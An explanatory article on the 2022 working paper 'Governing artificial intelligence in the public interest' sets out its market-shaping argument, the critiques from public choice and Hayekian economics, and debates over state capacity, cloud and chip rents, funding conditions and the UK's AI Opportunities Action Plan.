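# "Governing artificial intelligence in the public interest": the 2022 working paper by Mazzucato, Schaake, Krier and Entsminger

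## The paper, its authors and its central claim

*Governing artificial intelligence in the public interest* (2022) is a working paper on technology policy by the economist Mariana Mazzucato, the former politician Marietje Schaake, the policy researcher Seb Krier and the doctoral student Josh Entsminger. Its main subject is what people develop artificial intelligence (AI) for, which the four authors want governments to influence. They are also concerned with the harm that AI systems might do and the rules that could limit it, which are the subject of much writing on AI governance.

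Mazzucato, Schaake, Krier and Entsminger call their approach market shaping, the view that government helps create markets and should deliberately influence what they produce and who gains. Mazzucato's work usually contrasts this with market fixing, the view that government should act on markets only to correct particular faults, such as pollution that a factory does not pay for. The authors describe their recommendations in the abstract as "limited". This account of the paper is based on its abstract and published opening.

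### Publication

The paper is number WP 2022/12 in the working paper series of the Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose (IIPP) at University College London (UCL), and is dated 28 July 2022. Marietje Schaake's profile page at Stanford University's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies also lists it as a July 2022 working paper.

Researchers in economics and public policy circulate working papers before, or instead of, publishing them in a journal. The US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) issues its working papers "in preliminary form to encourage discussion and suggestions for revision before publication", without the review that its official publications receive. IIPP's rules may differ, but WP 2022/12 is still best read as a proposal for discussion.

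Mazzucato founded IIPP in 2017 and directs it. Its staff research economic value, innovation, public institutions and finance, teach students up to doctoral level and advise policymakers. According to *UCL Institute of Innovation and Public Purpose*, a page on Mazzucato's own website, governments need new skills and instruments to help create and shape markets, rather than only repair market failures, in which a market left alone allocates resources badly. The paper therefore applied to AI an approach that IIPP already favoured for the economy in general. Mazzucato had argued for this approach years earlier, drawing largely on other technologies, and the strengths and weaknesses of that argument carry over to the paper.

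### The four authors in 2022

Mazzucato was Professor in the Economics of Innovation and Public Value at UCL. She also chaired the World Health Organization's Council on the Economics of Health for All and co-chaired the Global Commission on the Economics of Water, according to the author note to *AI in the common interest* (Ramos and Mazzucato, 2022), a newspaper commentary published that December. She is best known for *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), in which she argues that governments, above all the US government, made the risky investments behind several major technologies before private firms came in. In its most famous chapter, she traces the internet, satellite positioning, the touchscreen and the voice assistant in Apple's iPhone to public funding.

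Schaake came to the subject from politics. According to the CyberPeace Institute, of which she was once president, she sat in the European Parliament for a Dutch liberal democratic party from 2009 to 2019 and worked there on trade, foreign affairs and technology. By February 2022, when she commented on the invasion of Ukraine in *Cyber warfare & disinformation play key role in Russia Ukraine conflict*, she was International Policy Director at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center and a senior adviser to the consultancy Eurasia Group. Her earlier publications at Stanford include a policy brief on deepfakes and disinformation (2020) and a commentary on the Pegasus spyware as a threat to democracy (2021).

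Krier is a lawyer who practised in international disputes and human rights before he joined the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence in 2018. He became its head of regulation and led a review of AI in the public sector, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Séb Krier* describes as the world's first comprehensive one. He then worked as a senior technology policy researcher at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center and later moved to the AI company DeepMind. The Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust's biography lists the posts in that order but doesn't date the move, so it is uncertain whether he was at Stanford or DeepMind when the paper came out.

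Entsminger was a PhD student in innovation and public policy at IIPP and had already written with Mazzucato about how digital platforms create and allocate value, in a February 2021 article listed on Entsminger's author page at Project Syndicate, a commentary site. In August 2022, a few weeks after the working paper, The Jordan Times ran *Who will establish metaverse ethics?*, an article on virtual reality by Entsminger and two co-authors. They argued that most firms developing AI have business models that openly conflict with the ethical standards the public wants, so independent parties should propose ways of governing a new technology before the industry settles on regulating itself.

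Two of the four authors worked at an institute for the economics of innovation, and the other two had a background in law, legislation and human rights. Concerns from both backgrounds appear in the paper's opening.

### National AI strategies before ChatGPT

The paper appeared four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced a mass public to AI systems that write text. Governments were already making AI policy by then. Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017, and more than 60 countries followed within five years, according to *G20.AI*, a survey by Vats and Natarajan (2022) for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. Twenty European Union member states had a national strategy by 2021. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies that tracks national AI policies in a public database, counted over 620 of them.

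There was much less legislation. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) searched the legislative records of 25 countries for bills containing the words "artificial intelligence". The number that became law rose from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021. The search is crude, since a law can govern AI without using the term or use the term only in passing. It also covers fewer countries than the OECD database, so the two counts are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that governments had produced plans for AI much faster than laws on it.

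Neither count shows what the plans were for, because a strategy would add one to the total whether it aimed at national prestige, exports, better hospitals or all of these. The criticism that Mazzucato, Schaake, Krier and Entsminger make in their abstract concerns this question of purpose.

### The argument of the abstract

The authors begin with the standing that others give to AI, as the defining general-purpose technology of the early 21st century. A general-purpose technology is one that most sectors use and that prompts further inventions in them, as electricity did. The term comes from economics, and the "GPT" in ChatGPT has nothing to do with it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a working paper that a journal published three years later, gave such technologies three marks:

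- Many other sectors use the technology as an input.
- It has the potential for continuing technical improvement.
- Progress in it makes research in the sectors that use it more productive. A faster computer chip, for instance, may make it worthwhile for a carmaker to develop an engine control that a slower chip could not run.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded from this that the technology's producers and users each gain from the other side's inventions, but that neither takes full account of those gains if they deal with each other only through ordinary purchases. The result is "too little, too late" innovation on both sides. Each side also has trouble forecasting what the other will develop, which may slow both down further. The theory therefore offers a reason for some coordination beyond the market, but only to get more innovation, sooner. Mazzucato and her co-authors need a further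 premise to conclude that a government should have a view on what the technology is for.

That premise comes from their description of nations, which they write are racing for leadership in AI and rely on horizontal innovation policy to make their own industries competitive. Horizontal innovation policy supports innovation in general, without choosing its purposes. The standard example is a tax credit for research, which lowers a firm's taxes whether its research will lead to a cancer test or a better way of placing advertisements. Criscuolo and Lalanne (2024), in *A New Approach for Better Industrial Strategies*, define the wider category of horizontal industrial policy as measures open to all firms, whatever their activity, technology or location, and targeted policy as measures open only to some.

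The paper's description does not quite fit this definition. Criscuolo and Lalanne, economists at the OECD, would call a grant programme targeted if it were for AI alone, because it picks out a technology. Their example of an AI leadership strategy combines research grants, training programmes, public purchasing and industry boards. The charge makes better sense if "horizontal" refers to purposes, since a government may choose AI over other technologies and still leave entirely open what firms do with it. Criscuolo and Lalanne draw a similar line when they contrast strategies that start from a problem with strategies that start from a solution, such as a technology, as a race for leadership in AI does.

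They add that many real strategies mix the two, and that some measures in national AI strategies stem from a wish to protect human rights and democratic values. States have therefore not ignored the purposes of AI altogether, and the abstract does not claim that they have. In it, Mazzucato and her co-authors ask national and global administrations to focus more on the direction of AI innovation.

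The direction of innovation means which problems people develop a technology to solve, as distinct from how fast it advances. Mazzucato (2018) opens *Mission-oriented innovation policies* with the sentence "Innovation has not only a rate but also a direction". To use applications that Ramos and Mazzucato mention in their commentary, two countries could spend the same sum on AI and progress at the same speed, but one might end up with more accurate medical diagnosis and better power storage while the other had facial recognition for monitoring political dissent. Investment or patent figures could look similar in both countries.

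Policy can be concerned with direction and still provide general support. In the 2018 article, Mazzucato held that horizontal policies and policies aimed at particular goals have to work together, and nothing in the 2022 paper's abstract contradicts this.

The authors propose market shaping as the remedy, since it can help align dealings between public bodies and private firms so that AI develops in ways that advance public interests. Mazzucato's 2018 article, which is not specifically about AI, shows more clearly how a government might do this. Public agencies with a defined goal choose what to fund, and other measures, such as tax relief for green investment, then make it more profitable for firms to pursue the same goal. Firms still decide whether to take part and which solution to try.

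Finally, the authors argue that market shaping for AI requires a bolder global technology policy agenda, covering relationships between states and other actors both while AI is being developed and as its use spreads. The abstract doesn't explain why the agenda should be global, but the AI race is a likely reason. A government that expects its rivals to prioritize speed may hesitate to slow its own firms down for a public purpose, and an agreement among governments would ease that worry. Entsminger had taken a related position in December 2021, in a co-written commentary that called for a multilateral process to keep countries' digital rules from diverging.

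### Public money, inequality and human rights

Stanford's Cyber Policy Center published the first paragraph of *Governing artificial intelligence in the public interest*. This paragraph contains a historical argument that is not in the abstract. The authors write that the United States government played a leading part in funding AI research and the infrastructure that brought its results to market. This spending began in the 1950s and has continued since, and large technology corporations still benefit from it. Early investment in computing capacity, for example, helped make possible the powerful AI tools of recent years.

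If that history is right, it helps the authors' case by undermining the picture of AI as a private market that the state would be entering from outside. The state helped to build that market, which also gives the public some claim to a share in the results, for instance through conditions on future funding. That claim is harder to extend beyond the United States, whose government is the only one the paragraph mentions. A country that paid for little of the early research cannot appeal to its past spending, and would have to base its case for steering AI on the technology's effects on its own population.

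As more organisations adopt AI, the authors want attention to turn to the systemic harms that could follow from its "under-governed application". Some problems have already surfaced, they write, and others need preventing. They warn in particular that the unregulated expansion of AI may worsen economic inequality and may violate human rights. Taken alone, these warnings would also support a much more conventional programme of regulation, which a believer in market fixing could accept. The authors go beyond regulation because of the history of public investment and the point about direction.

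It is less clear what they mean by the public interest. The abstract uses the phrase without defining it. The published opening suggests that it includes less inequality and respect for human rights. A library catalogue entry, on the author page APO's *Marietje Schaake* at the Analysis & Policy Observatory in Australia, describes the paper in one line as a proposal to build AI into policies for a "sustainable, equitable and green digital economy". Equity matches the concern with inequality, but neither the abstract nor the published opening mentions the environment, and the catalogue line doesn't mention human rights. These aims can also conflict. An AI system that saves energy by tracking when people are at home would serve the green economy but might reduce their privacy.

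## Shaping markets compared with fixing them

Economists who want government to act in a market usually begin by looking for a market failure. Many standard cases involve an externality, a cost or benefit to people outside a transaction. A driver who joins a busy road slows everyone else down and pays nothing for it, so roads become too crowded. A company can't charge everyone who benefits from a basic scientific discovery, so companies do too little basic research. According to market failure theory, government should correct such failures, for example with a congestion charge or a research grant, and otherwise leave the market alone.

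Economists such as James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who helped to found public choice theory, warn that governments fail too. They assume that politicians and officials respond to incentives, such as votes and bigger agency budgets, as people in business do. A firm that stands to gain millions from a subsidy will lobby for it, while the taxpayers who each lose a few pence will not bother to object. A case for intervention therefore has to show both that the market has failed and that politics can solve the problem, as Karlson, Sandström and Wennberg argue in *Bureaucrats or Markets in Innovation Policy?* (2021).

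Mazzucato replies to both theories that government doesn't enter markets from outside, because it helped to build them. The working paper's history of AI funding implies the same. In *The inclusive entrepreneurial state*, published four months before the working paper, Mazzucato (2022) describes markets as outcomes of interactions between public bodies, private firms and civil society. She borrows from Karl Polanyi, who argued that governments had to intervene constantly to create the so-called free market and keep it open.

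Mazzucato's modern examples are mostly American. The National Science Foundation paid for basic research, the military research agency DARPA and the National Institutes of Health paid for applied research, and the Small Business Innovation Research programme financed young companies. In biotechnology and nanotechnology, she writes, private businesses tended to invest only once they could clearly foresee returns. If public bodies help to make markets, they have reason to consider what those markets should produce.

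Mazzucato is less clear about how much of market failure theory she wants to keep. In an earlier reply to critics, Nesta's *One swallow does not a summer make*, she wrote that understanding how markets are shaped should complement fixing their failures. By 2022 she was calling the theory a possible "active barrier" to policies that create new markets. The earlier position is easier to defend, because a government that shapes markets will still need to deal with market failures such as traffic and pollution.

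### The argument in four steps

Mazzucato does not set her case out as a formal argument, but its main steps are these:

1. Innovation has a direction as well as a rate.
2. Public decisions already influence that direction.
3. Private incentives need not favour public goals.
4. Governments should therefore choose a direction openly.

Nearly all economists would agree that innovation has a direction. Mazzucato and Gernone (2024), in a commentary for Project Syndicate, illustrate this by comparing the internet with the American telephone network. The internet's early designers, whose work DARPA helped to coordinate, adopted an "end-to-end" principle, under which the network simply delivers data and anyone can build new services on it. The telephone network, run by private monopolies, was closed to outside inventors. In 1955 AT&T persuaded the Federal Communications Commission to ban a device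 that reduced noise on telephone receivers. The example also counts against trusting government to choose well, because a public regulator imposed the ban.

Mazzucato often uses GPS, the satellite positioning system, to illustrate the influence of public decisions. According to Mazzucato and Gernone, the US Department of Defense designed GPS to coordinate military assets and degraded the public signal on national security grounds. Civilian use still grew until it surpassed military use. The Clinton administration then made the system more responsive to civil and commercial users around the world, and firms used it for navigation, logistics and location-based services.

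The Pentagon's investment affected what private firms could invent later, but that doesn't mean anyone in government was aiming at those inventions. Mingardi (2015), in *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State*, makes this objection about the internet. He regards the commercial internet as a fortunate by-product of defence grants to universities, and argues that Mazzucato mistakes by-products for the results of deliberate direction. The Clinton decision is better evidence for her, because officials did intend to help civilian users. But they acted after those users had shown how valuable the signal was, and they left firms to decide what to build with it. In that respect the decision was closer to general support for innovation than to a programme with a chosen goal.

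A few clear exceptions are enough to establish the claim that private incentives need not favour public goals. Boudreaux disputes the claim in *Mission Impossible* (2026), arguing that markets will move in a green direction without government because fossil fuels will become scarcer and more expensive, clean energy will become cheaper, and many consumers prefer green products. Those pressures exist, but none makes the buyer or seller of coal pay for the damage its emissions cause. Prices could move in the right direction but decades too late. An AI developer has a similar reason to neglect a diagnostic tool if the patients who need it most can't pay.

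The final step depends on governments choosing well enough to justify the cost, and the other three steps give no reason to think they will. Stating goals openly does let voters argue about them, whereas voters may never notice how a tax rule or a purchasing contract steers research. That is a good reason for governments to disclose the influence they already have, but it doesn't justify seeking more.

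### A hypothetical comparison

Suppose, using invented figures, a government has £100 million to spend on AI. It could offer companies a tax credit worth 20% of their spending on AI research, in which case the money would run out once they had claimed for £500 million of research. Or it could run a programme that aims to help hospitals raise the share of lung cancer cases found at an early stage from 30% to 40% within five years.

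| | General tax credit | Hospital diagnosis programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the problem? | Each company | The government |
| Who chooses the technical solution? | Each company | Each bidder, subject to hospital trials |
| What does the government pay for? | Eligible research spending | Trials, data and tools that work |
| What can it adjust later? | The rate and the definition of research | The goal, the tests and the purchases |
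| How could it waste the money? | Companies claim for research they would have done anyway | The goal is a poor one, or nobody reaches it |

With the tax credit, the government would have to estimate how much of the £500 million of research companies would have done anyway. If they would have spent £450 million without the credit, the £100 million of public money bought only £50 million of additional research. The hospital programme gives the government far more control over the purpose of the work, but the government can't ensure that a good bidder comes forward or that doctors use the winning tool.

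The programme is a small example of mission-oriented policy, in which a government sets a public goal and coordinates investment, purchasing and regulation to reach it. Mazzucato's model is the Apollo programme, in which President Kennedy set the goal of landing on the Moon and NASA worked with companies in many industries to reach it. She calls this "picking the willing" rather than picking winners, meaning that the government supports organisations that agree to work on the problem and does not commit in advance to one firm or technology.

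### Can governments know enough?

An old objection to such policies comes from Friedrich Hayek, who argued that knowledge about costs, customers and opportunities is scattered among millions of people and that no central body can collect it. The economist Arthur Diamond applied this argument to Mazzucato in an IMF (2020) profile. He said that her thesis sounded too much like central planning, and that officials are not immersed enough in problems to pursue hunches and benefit from accidents as entrepreneurs do.

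Mazzucato replied that she wants the state to give the economy direction, not to plan it. She also disputed that governments are bad at following hunches, pointing out that the United States spent billions on GPS long before Uber depended on it. This is a good answer to anyone who says that governments cannot innovate, but a weaker one to Hayek, because the armed forces were building GPS for their own use and knew what they needed. The same point supports the hypothetical hospital programme, at least where the government runs the hospitals and can ask its own doctors what they need.

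Boudreaux's version of the objection is that once the choice is made, a company that loses money has to stop, but a government can carry on. His example is the supersonic airliner. Boeing dropped its design in 1971 after five years, while Britain and France spent 14 years and more than $2 billion on Concorde, which never made a profit for either government. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because the US government was paying most of the cost of Boeing's aircraft and the project ended when Congress refused further money. Congress therefore did more than the market to stop it. Boudreaux is still right that Concorde's sponsors continued for years at a loss.

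Mazzucato accepts that some public investments will fail. In her Nesta reply, she compares the electric carmaker Tesla, which received a $465 million guaranteed loan from the US Department of Energy and prospered, with the solar company Solyndra, which received a similar amount and did very badly. She writes that any venture capitalist expects many failures for each success, so government should judge its investments as a portfolio. In *Collective value creation* (2022), she adds that the aim should be to make failures cheap and learn from them quickly.

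This answers critics who treat every failed public investment, such as Solyndra, as a scandal, but it doesn't fully answer Boudreaux. Venture capitalists learn from their returns which investments worked. A government that pursues public goals needs some other measure, and Mazzucato herself advises setting goals that are targeted, measurable and time-bound. But in a 2021 survey of people who work on missions by the Danish organisation DDC, only 25% of the 139 respondents who answered a question about their mission's design reported a clearly defined target, and 11% reported a clear plan for monitoring and evaluation.

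The OECD's *Delivering on mission co-developed strategic agendas* argues that conventional evaluation methods suit missions badly because they assess each grant or rule in isolation, when the point of a mission is the added effect of combining them. The criticism is fair, but it also means that a government may be unable to tell for years whether a mission is failing.

### Evidence from business subsidies

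Karlson and colleagues support the knowledge objection with studies of how public money has affected firms. They cite a review of 77 studies of government support, which found varied results and frequent flaws in method. One common problem is that firms choose whether to apply for help, so those that receive it already differ from the rest. In Sweden, for instance, researchers compared 1,244 firms that had received business advice with more than 90,000 others. The advised firms seemed to grow faster, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for which firms had sought advice.

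Studies of the US Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, which Mazzucato cites as a success, have had mixed results. One from 2000 found that the programme's grants mainly replaced private money, while one from 2017 found that they made energy firms more innovative.

These findings are a reason for caution about claims that public support pays for itself, but most of them concern advice, grants and tax credits with no particular public goal. They therefore count against horizontal policy at least as much as against missions. Karlson and colleagues themselves say that few conclusions can be drawn about how well research tax credits work. The evidence is still relevant to missions, because the OECD found that most of them rely on instruments that predate them, especially grants.

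### Capture by interest groups

When a government announces a direction, companies also learn what to lobby for. Karlson and colleagues cite a German study in which subsidised loans sometimes went to firms whose managers had personal connections to the funding agencies, rather than to the firms that needed them most. In Spain, generous support for renewable energy led to a bubble in solar and wind power and to considerable corruption, and the government eventually withdrew payments it had promised for future years. Karlson and colleagues also describe "subsidy entrepreneurs", low-productivity firms that become good at winning grants.

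Mazzucato wants government to redesign markets, but companies keep capturing that same government. The economist Luigi Zingales raised this problem in a September 2026 podcast with her, Chicago Booth Review's *Can Capitalism Serve the Common Good?*, where he said that every lobbyist in Washington has a story about how a client serves the common good.

In *The inclusive entrepreneurial state*, Mazzucato answers that passivity makes capture easier. She argues that when a public sector believes it can only fix the problems business leaves behind, it loses confidence, and vested interests can then push it around. She gives little evidence for this, and the Spanish case suggests that ambitious programmes attract lobbyists too. She has better evidence that governments can be captured even when they stick to general measures. In the Nesta piece, she notes that the American venture capital industry's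 association lobbied to halve capital gains tax at the end of the 1970s. AT&T likewise got its ban through an ordinary regulator.

Boudreaux rightly criticises Mazzucato for dismissing public choice theory as lacking empirical evidence. He cites tests by the economist William Niskanen, published in 1975, which supported predictions that public agencies overspend and produce inefficiently. A mission won't necessarily overspend, but a government should design it with that risk in mind. The hospital programme, for example, could publish its test results and let independent clinicians judge the bids.

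### Selected successes

Mingardi, who runs a free-market think tank in Milan, also objects to Mazzucato's choice of cases. He writes that she draws a general law from the United States in the twentieth century and passes over the many industrial policies that European governments openly pursued. Public spending in Western democracies rose from about 10% of national income to more than 40% over that century, so it would be surprising if none of it had been connected with an important invention. Britain industrialised while its government spent mainly on defence and war debt. He adds that private companies created the railways, which Mazzucato lists among the innovations that began with public investment.

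Mazzucato replies that people have misread her claim. She notes that her chapter on the iPhone is titled "The State behind the iPhone" and that she never said the state created it. She also writes that government investment does not always succeed. This answers the caricature, but a list of successes with a few admitted failures can't show how often missions work, which would require counting both the missions that succeeded and those that failed.

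In *The State of the Entrepreneurial State*, Batbaatar, Larsson and colleagues searched the literature for empirical accounts of missions and found 28 papers covering 49 cases. They classed 59% as still running, 33% as successful and 8% as failures, or about four successes for every failure among those that had finished. The true success rate is probably lower, because researchers study projects that survive and agencies play down those that fail. Two of the team, Sandström and Wennberg, had written the critique with Karlson, so sympathy for Mazzucato is unlikely to explain the favourable ratio.

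A longer version, *How Fares the Entrepreneurial State?* (Batbaatar, Larsson and colleagues, 2024), found that technological and agricultural missions seemed to succeed more often than those with social or ecological aims. This is a problem for the working paper, because its published opening focuses mainly on inequality and human rights. A mission to make AI reduce inequality, unlike one to improve cancer detection, does not resemble the projects with the stronger record. None of the cases included a cost-benefit analysis or a discussion of what the money could have achieved elsewhere.

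Newer missions may eventually provide better evidence. Governments have launched more than 260 since the late 2010s, according to the OECD's *Forging New Frontiers in Mission‑Oriented Innovation Policies*. The OECD studied about 100 missions that aim to cut greenhouse gas emissions and judged them a marked improvement on older innovation policies, according to the summary in its *Enlisting actors, programmes and budgets from science, technology and innovation and beyond*. But science and innovation authorities still led most of them and concentrated on new technology, although success also depended on regulation and changes in behaviour.

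### Does market failure already cover direction?

A defender of market fixing could accept much of Mazzucato's case and still see no need for a new theory. Mingardi points out that the category of market failure is already broad enough to justify action on health care, education, competition, the environment and energy. Mazzucato herself writes that many of the most significant social challenges, including climate change, count as negative externalities. She objects that the usual remedies, such as a carbon tax, leave the direction of change to the market.

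A carbon tax partly sets a direction, because it lets companies choose between wind, solar and nuclear power but makes all three more attractive than coal. A government could treat AI similarly, by taxing or restricting uses that harm third parties and subsidising those that benefit people other than the buyer. On a broad definition, the coordination problem that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg found in general-purpose technologies is also a market failure. Karlson and colleagues even say that the idea of the entrepreneurial state relies on market failure theory, which is hard to reconcile with Mazzucato's frequent attacks on that theory.

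The theory is less useful when the goal is something other than efficiency. A market can be efficient, in the economic sense that nobody could gain without someone else losing, and still give most of the benefits to a few people. Economists usually address that problem with taxes and welfare payments. Mazzucato wants governments and companies to agree on a fairer division in advance, and in the Chicago Booth Review podcast she described the common good as an objective rather than a correction. The working paper's concern with human rights also goes beyond efficiency, since a person's claim not to be tracked does not depend on what the tracking is worth to others.

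The two approaches also require different evidence. A market fixer would want to know whether companies undersupply tools for finding lung cancer, and whether correcting this would cost more than it gained. If companies began to supply enough of them without help, the case for the hospital programme would end. A market shaper would start from the goal of earlier diagnosis and, as Mazzucato recommends, evaluate the programme continuously. That lets a government act before a market exists, when there is no failure to measure. But nobody has to show that the £100 million would do at least as much good there as elsewhere, unless the government adds that requirement.

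## State capacity, public money and concentrated power

A government that wants to steer AI has to work largely through companies, which usually know the technology better than its officials do. The working paper's abstract doesn't set out terms for dealing with them. The closest dated account is a December 2022 commentary by Mazzucato and Gabriela Ramos of the UN agency UNESCO, but it is a separate text and can't establish what the working paper recommends.

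### Outsourcing and lost skills

State capacity means the skills, staff, infrastructure and authority that a government needs to carry out its policies. Ramos and Mazzucato argue that governments have invested too little in it and that outsourcing has made the shortage worse. When a department hires a company to build its systems, its own staff get no practice in building them and will struggle to judge what a system should cost, what it can do and what the contract should require. If the terms are weak, Ramos and Mazzucato write, companies "can easily capture the agenda". A company with that much influence is unlikely to recommend that the department do later work itself.

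The commentary only implies that weak skills lead to weak contracts, and gives no example. An essay in *Code Dependency* on the Labour government's AI policy (Shearer and Davies, 2026) describes a possible British example. Babylon Health, which offered remote medical appointments and an AI chatbot, told the National Health Service (NHS) that it would save money because many patients would need only the chatbot. The savings did not materialise, and the company collapsed. The NHS might have seen through the claim if it had employed more engineers, but Babylon also oversold its AI to venture capitalists, whose job is to judge such companies.

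Ramos and Mazzucato want governments to be able to develop AI for sensitive systems without relying on private firms. They also want conditions on public funding, and rules that make large technology companies more open. They call cooperation with business inevitable and desirable, because businesses have so much of the expertise, and they don't propose that the state build everything.

Britain has since shown that a government can acquire some of that expertise quickly. Its AI Security Institute had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 leading models by January 2026, according to *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its hires include people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Shearer and Davies admire the institute but worry that it may end up giving the companies free testing and publicity.

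Being able to test a company's model also does not mean the government can do without the company. The government's in-house tools are more modest, such as a meeting note-taker that supports 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities. DSIT reported that the government's commercial strategy for AI "prioritises buying from the market".

### Rents from cloud computing, chips and data

A poor negotiator does more damage when few suppliers are competing for the work, because the supplier may be able to charge economic rent. This is income from controlling something scarce, beyond what was needed to bring it into use.

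Suppose, with invented figures, that a cloud company can run a hospital's records for £6 million a year and make an acceptable profit. A rival would charge the same, but moving the records would cost the hospital £12 million, or £4 million a year over a three-year contract. The first company can therefore charge almost £10 million a year before the hospital would save money by leaving, and nearly £4 million of that is economic rent. A skilled buyer would have reduced the cost of moving in advance by requiring file formats and software that other suppliers could use.

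Mazzucato and the competition economist Tommaso Valletti wrote in The Jordan Times' *Governing AI for the public interest* (2025) that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control 67% of the cloud computing market. Darling (2026) writes in *Who owns the future?* that Amazon and Microsoft alone have up to 80% of the UK market. A company can win a large market share by being cheaper or better, so these figures don't establish that anyone is earning rent. Darling's stronger evidence is an estimate by the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, that restrictive licensing makes British customers overpay by at least £500 million a year.

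Nvidia is the dominant chip company. Programmers need its CUDA software to use its processors, and CUDA has become an industry standard, as Davies and Vipra (2025) explain in *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. A laboratory that has written its programs for CUDA would have to adapt them before using a competitor's chips, even cheaper ones. Davies and Vipra suggest that regulators could require fair access to such technologies.

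Companies can also earn rents from people's attention. Mazzucato and Valletti argue that Amazon and Google have used their position as gatekeepers to extract "algorithmic attention rents". A shopping site, for instance, can place a paid result above a better one, and few customers will notice or go elsewhere. They fear that AI systems will develop in the same way and, among other problems, give people worse information. In a Project Syndicate commentary that February, Mazzucato called the platforms' business model "digital feudalism", a term she had coined in 2019.

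The rent companies earn from AI itself is harder to estimate. Shearer and Davies, in an essay on Labour's first months in office, note that generative AI was not yet profitable, although forecasters expected the industry to invest almost $250 billion in a year. Some later income will only repay that investment. They also recall the fall in technology shares after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, which some observers took as a sign that the leading companies had little protection from new rivals. If so, the lasting rents may go more to owners of chips and data centres than to developers of models.

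For a country like Britain, depending on foreign AI companies has drawbacks besides high prices. Darling writes that in 2026 the US government briefly placed export controls on Anthropic, and users around the world lost access to its most capable models until the controls were lifted. Dina (2026) reports in *UK tech chief wants pension funds to back AI startups* that American companies still dominated the UK government's AI contracts that June.

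### Conditions from award to enforcement

Conditionality means attaching enforceable obligations to public money, contracts or other support. Take the hypothetical programme for finding lung cancer earlier, and suppose that it awards one company £10 million. The process might go like this:

1. The government publishes its conditions before companies bid, so that they can allow for the cost.
2. The contract turns each condition into something an outsider can check. "Benefit patients" might become "find at least 90% of the tumours that a panel of radiologists finds, in each of five hospitals".
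3. The government pays £4 million at the start and keeps back £6 million until the results arrive.
4. Doctors and engineers with no stake in the company run the tests.
5. If the tool fails, the government withholds the rest. If the company later breaks a lasting promise, such as a price cap for the NHS, the government can reclaim money or let another firm make the tool.

The conditions could also give the public a share of the gains. Shearer and Davies suggest ownership stakes, shared datasets and openly available models in return for the use of government infrastructure. A stake lets taxpayers gain if the company's shares rise, but it doesn't necessarily give the government influence over the company's direction. In August 2025 the US government converted $8.9 billion in grants it had promised the chipmaker Intel into a 10% stake with no votes or board seats, according to *Wind of change*,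 in the newsletter betterthanrandom.

Davies and Vipra would consider asking users of public computers to publish their findings and share the models they train, while leaving them free to sell products later. They warn that strict requirements could deter valuable research. The companies a government most wants may be the first to decline, because they have other offers. If conditions cost a company £3 million, a grant of £10 million is worth £7 million to it. A firm with an £8 million offer on easier terms will turn the grant down, which may leave the government with weaker applicants that accept because they have no other backer. Governments therefore have good reason to impose only conditions that serve the programme's goal.

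Britain may also have too little bargaining power to demand much. Days after the government launched its AI fund, the former deputy prime minister Nick Clegg spoke of the country's "relatively marginal relevance" in the contest between China and the United States, and said that no one in their right mind would train a large language model there, as City AM's *UK is of ‘marginal relevance’* reported. Clegg has an interest in the debate, since he sits on the board of Nscale, an AI infrastructure company. His point is convincing for companies choosing where to train a model, but much less so for those that want NHS patients' data or a contract with a British ministry, which they can't get elsewhere.

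The more awkward problem for Ramos and Mazzucato is that setting conditions requires the skills they believe governments have lost. Someone has to choose the 90% threshold, and if it measures the wrong thing, the company may meet it without helping patients. Detailed specifications can also preserve a mistake. Britain's ARCHER2 supercomputer used only general-purpose processors, a design that Davies and Vipra report quickly became unsuitable as AI work grew. A government with few experts would do better to start with a small number of simple conditions and add others as its staff gain experience.

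### The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan

In January 2025 the British government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (DSIT, 2025), written by the technology adviser Matt Clifford. Parts of it resemble Mazzucato's arguments. One of its 50 recommendations is that government should buy AI as a "market shaper". Clifford also called for a more activist approach to creating national champions, closer to that of Japan's industry ministry in the 1960s than to the "invisible hand". A new unit, UK Sovereign AI, would offer companies investment, computing power and data. In exchange, it should get a share of the economic gains and some influence over how the most advanced AI is governed.

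Mazzucato and Valletti were not persuaded, and a month later they accused Keir Starmer's government of allocating billions to "vaguely defined AI-related initiatives that lack clear objectives". They also complained that public authorities usually offer technology companies lucrative deals without conditions. They wanted mandatory audits of how algorithms make money from users' attention, more support for small domestic firms, and a windfall tax on AI platforms to help pay for open-source AI. They thought reversing Google's purchase of the London company DeepMind was also worth considering.

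Their complaint about objectives is partly right. The plan has numerical targets, such as expanding the public AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030, but many measure how much AI the country has rather than what it achieves. Clifford did ask for influence in return for support, and wanted contracts to set standards and require evaluation. But "influence" is not an enforceable term, and the plan doesn't specify what would happen to a company that took the support and gave no influence in return.

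Clifford's plan also describes a programme much like the hypothetical one for lung cancer. The £21 million AI Diagnostic Fund pays for tools that read chest X-rays and CT scans across 66 NHS trusts. By January 2026, AI was assisting with a third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans, according to DSIT. The NHS has adopted the technology rapidly and for a clear public purpose, but neither the number of scans nor the government's headline claim to have met 38 of the plan's 50 actions measures how many cancers doctors found earlier.

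DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025) predicted that a few companies at the frontier of AI would "wield outsized global influence", a premise Mazzucato shares, and concluded that Britain should secure a stake while it could. Clifford had argued that a medium-sized country with tight public finances must attract talent and investors from abroad, and that underinvesting was riskier than investing too much.

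Shearer and Davies reply that a British champion with the same business model as OpenAI or Meta would have the same incentives, and that a larger company might buy it, as Google bought DeepMind. They think the plan would mainly change where companies develop AI, with little effect on what they develop. Location still matters because a British company pays tax in Britain and is less exposed to decisions in Washington. But Britain would get these benefits whether or not the industry worked on public goals.

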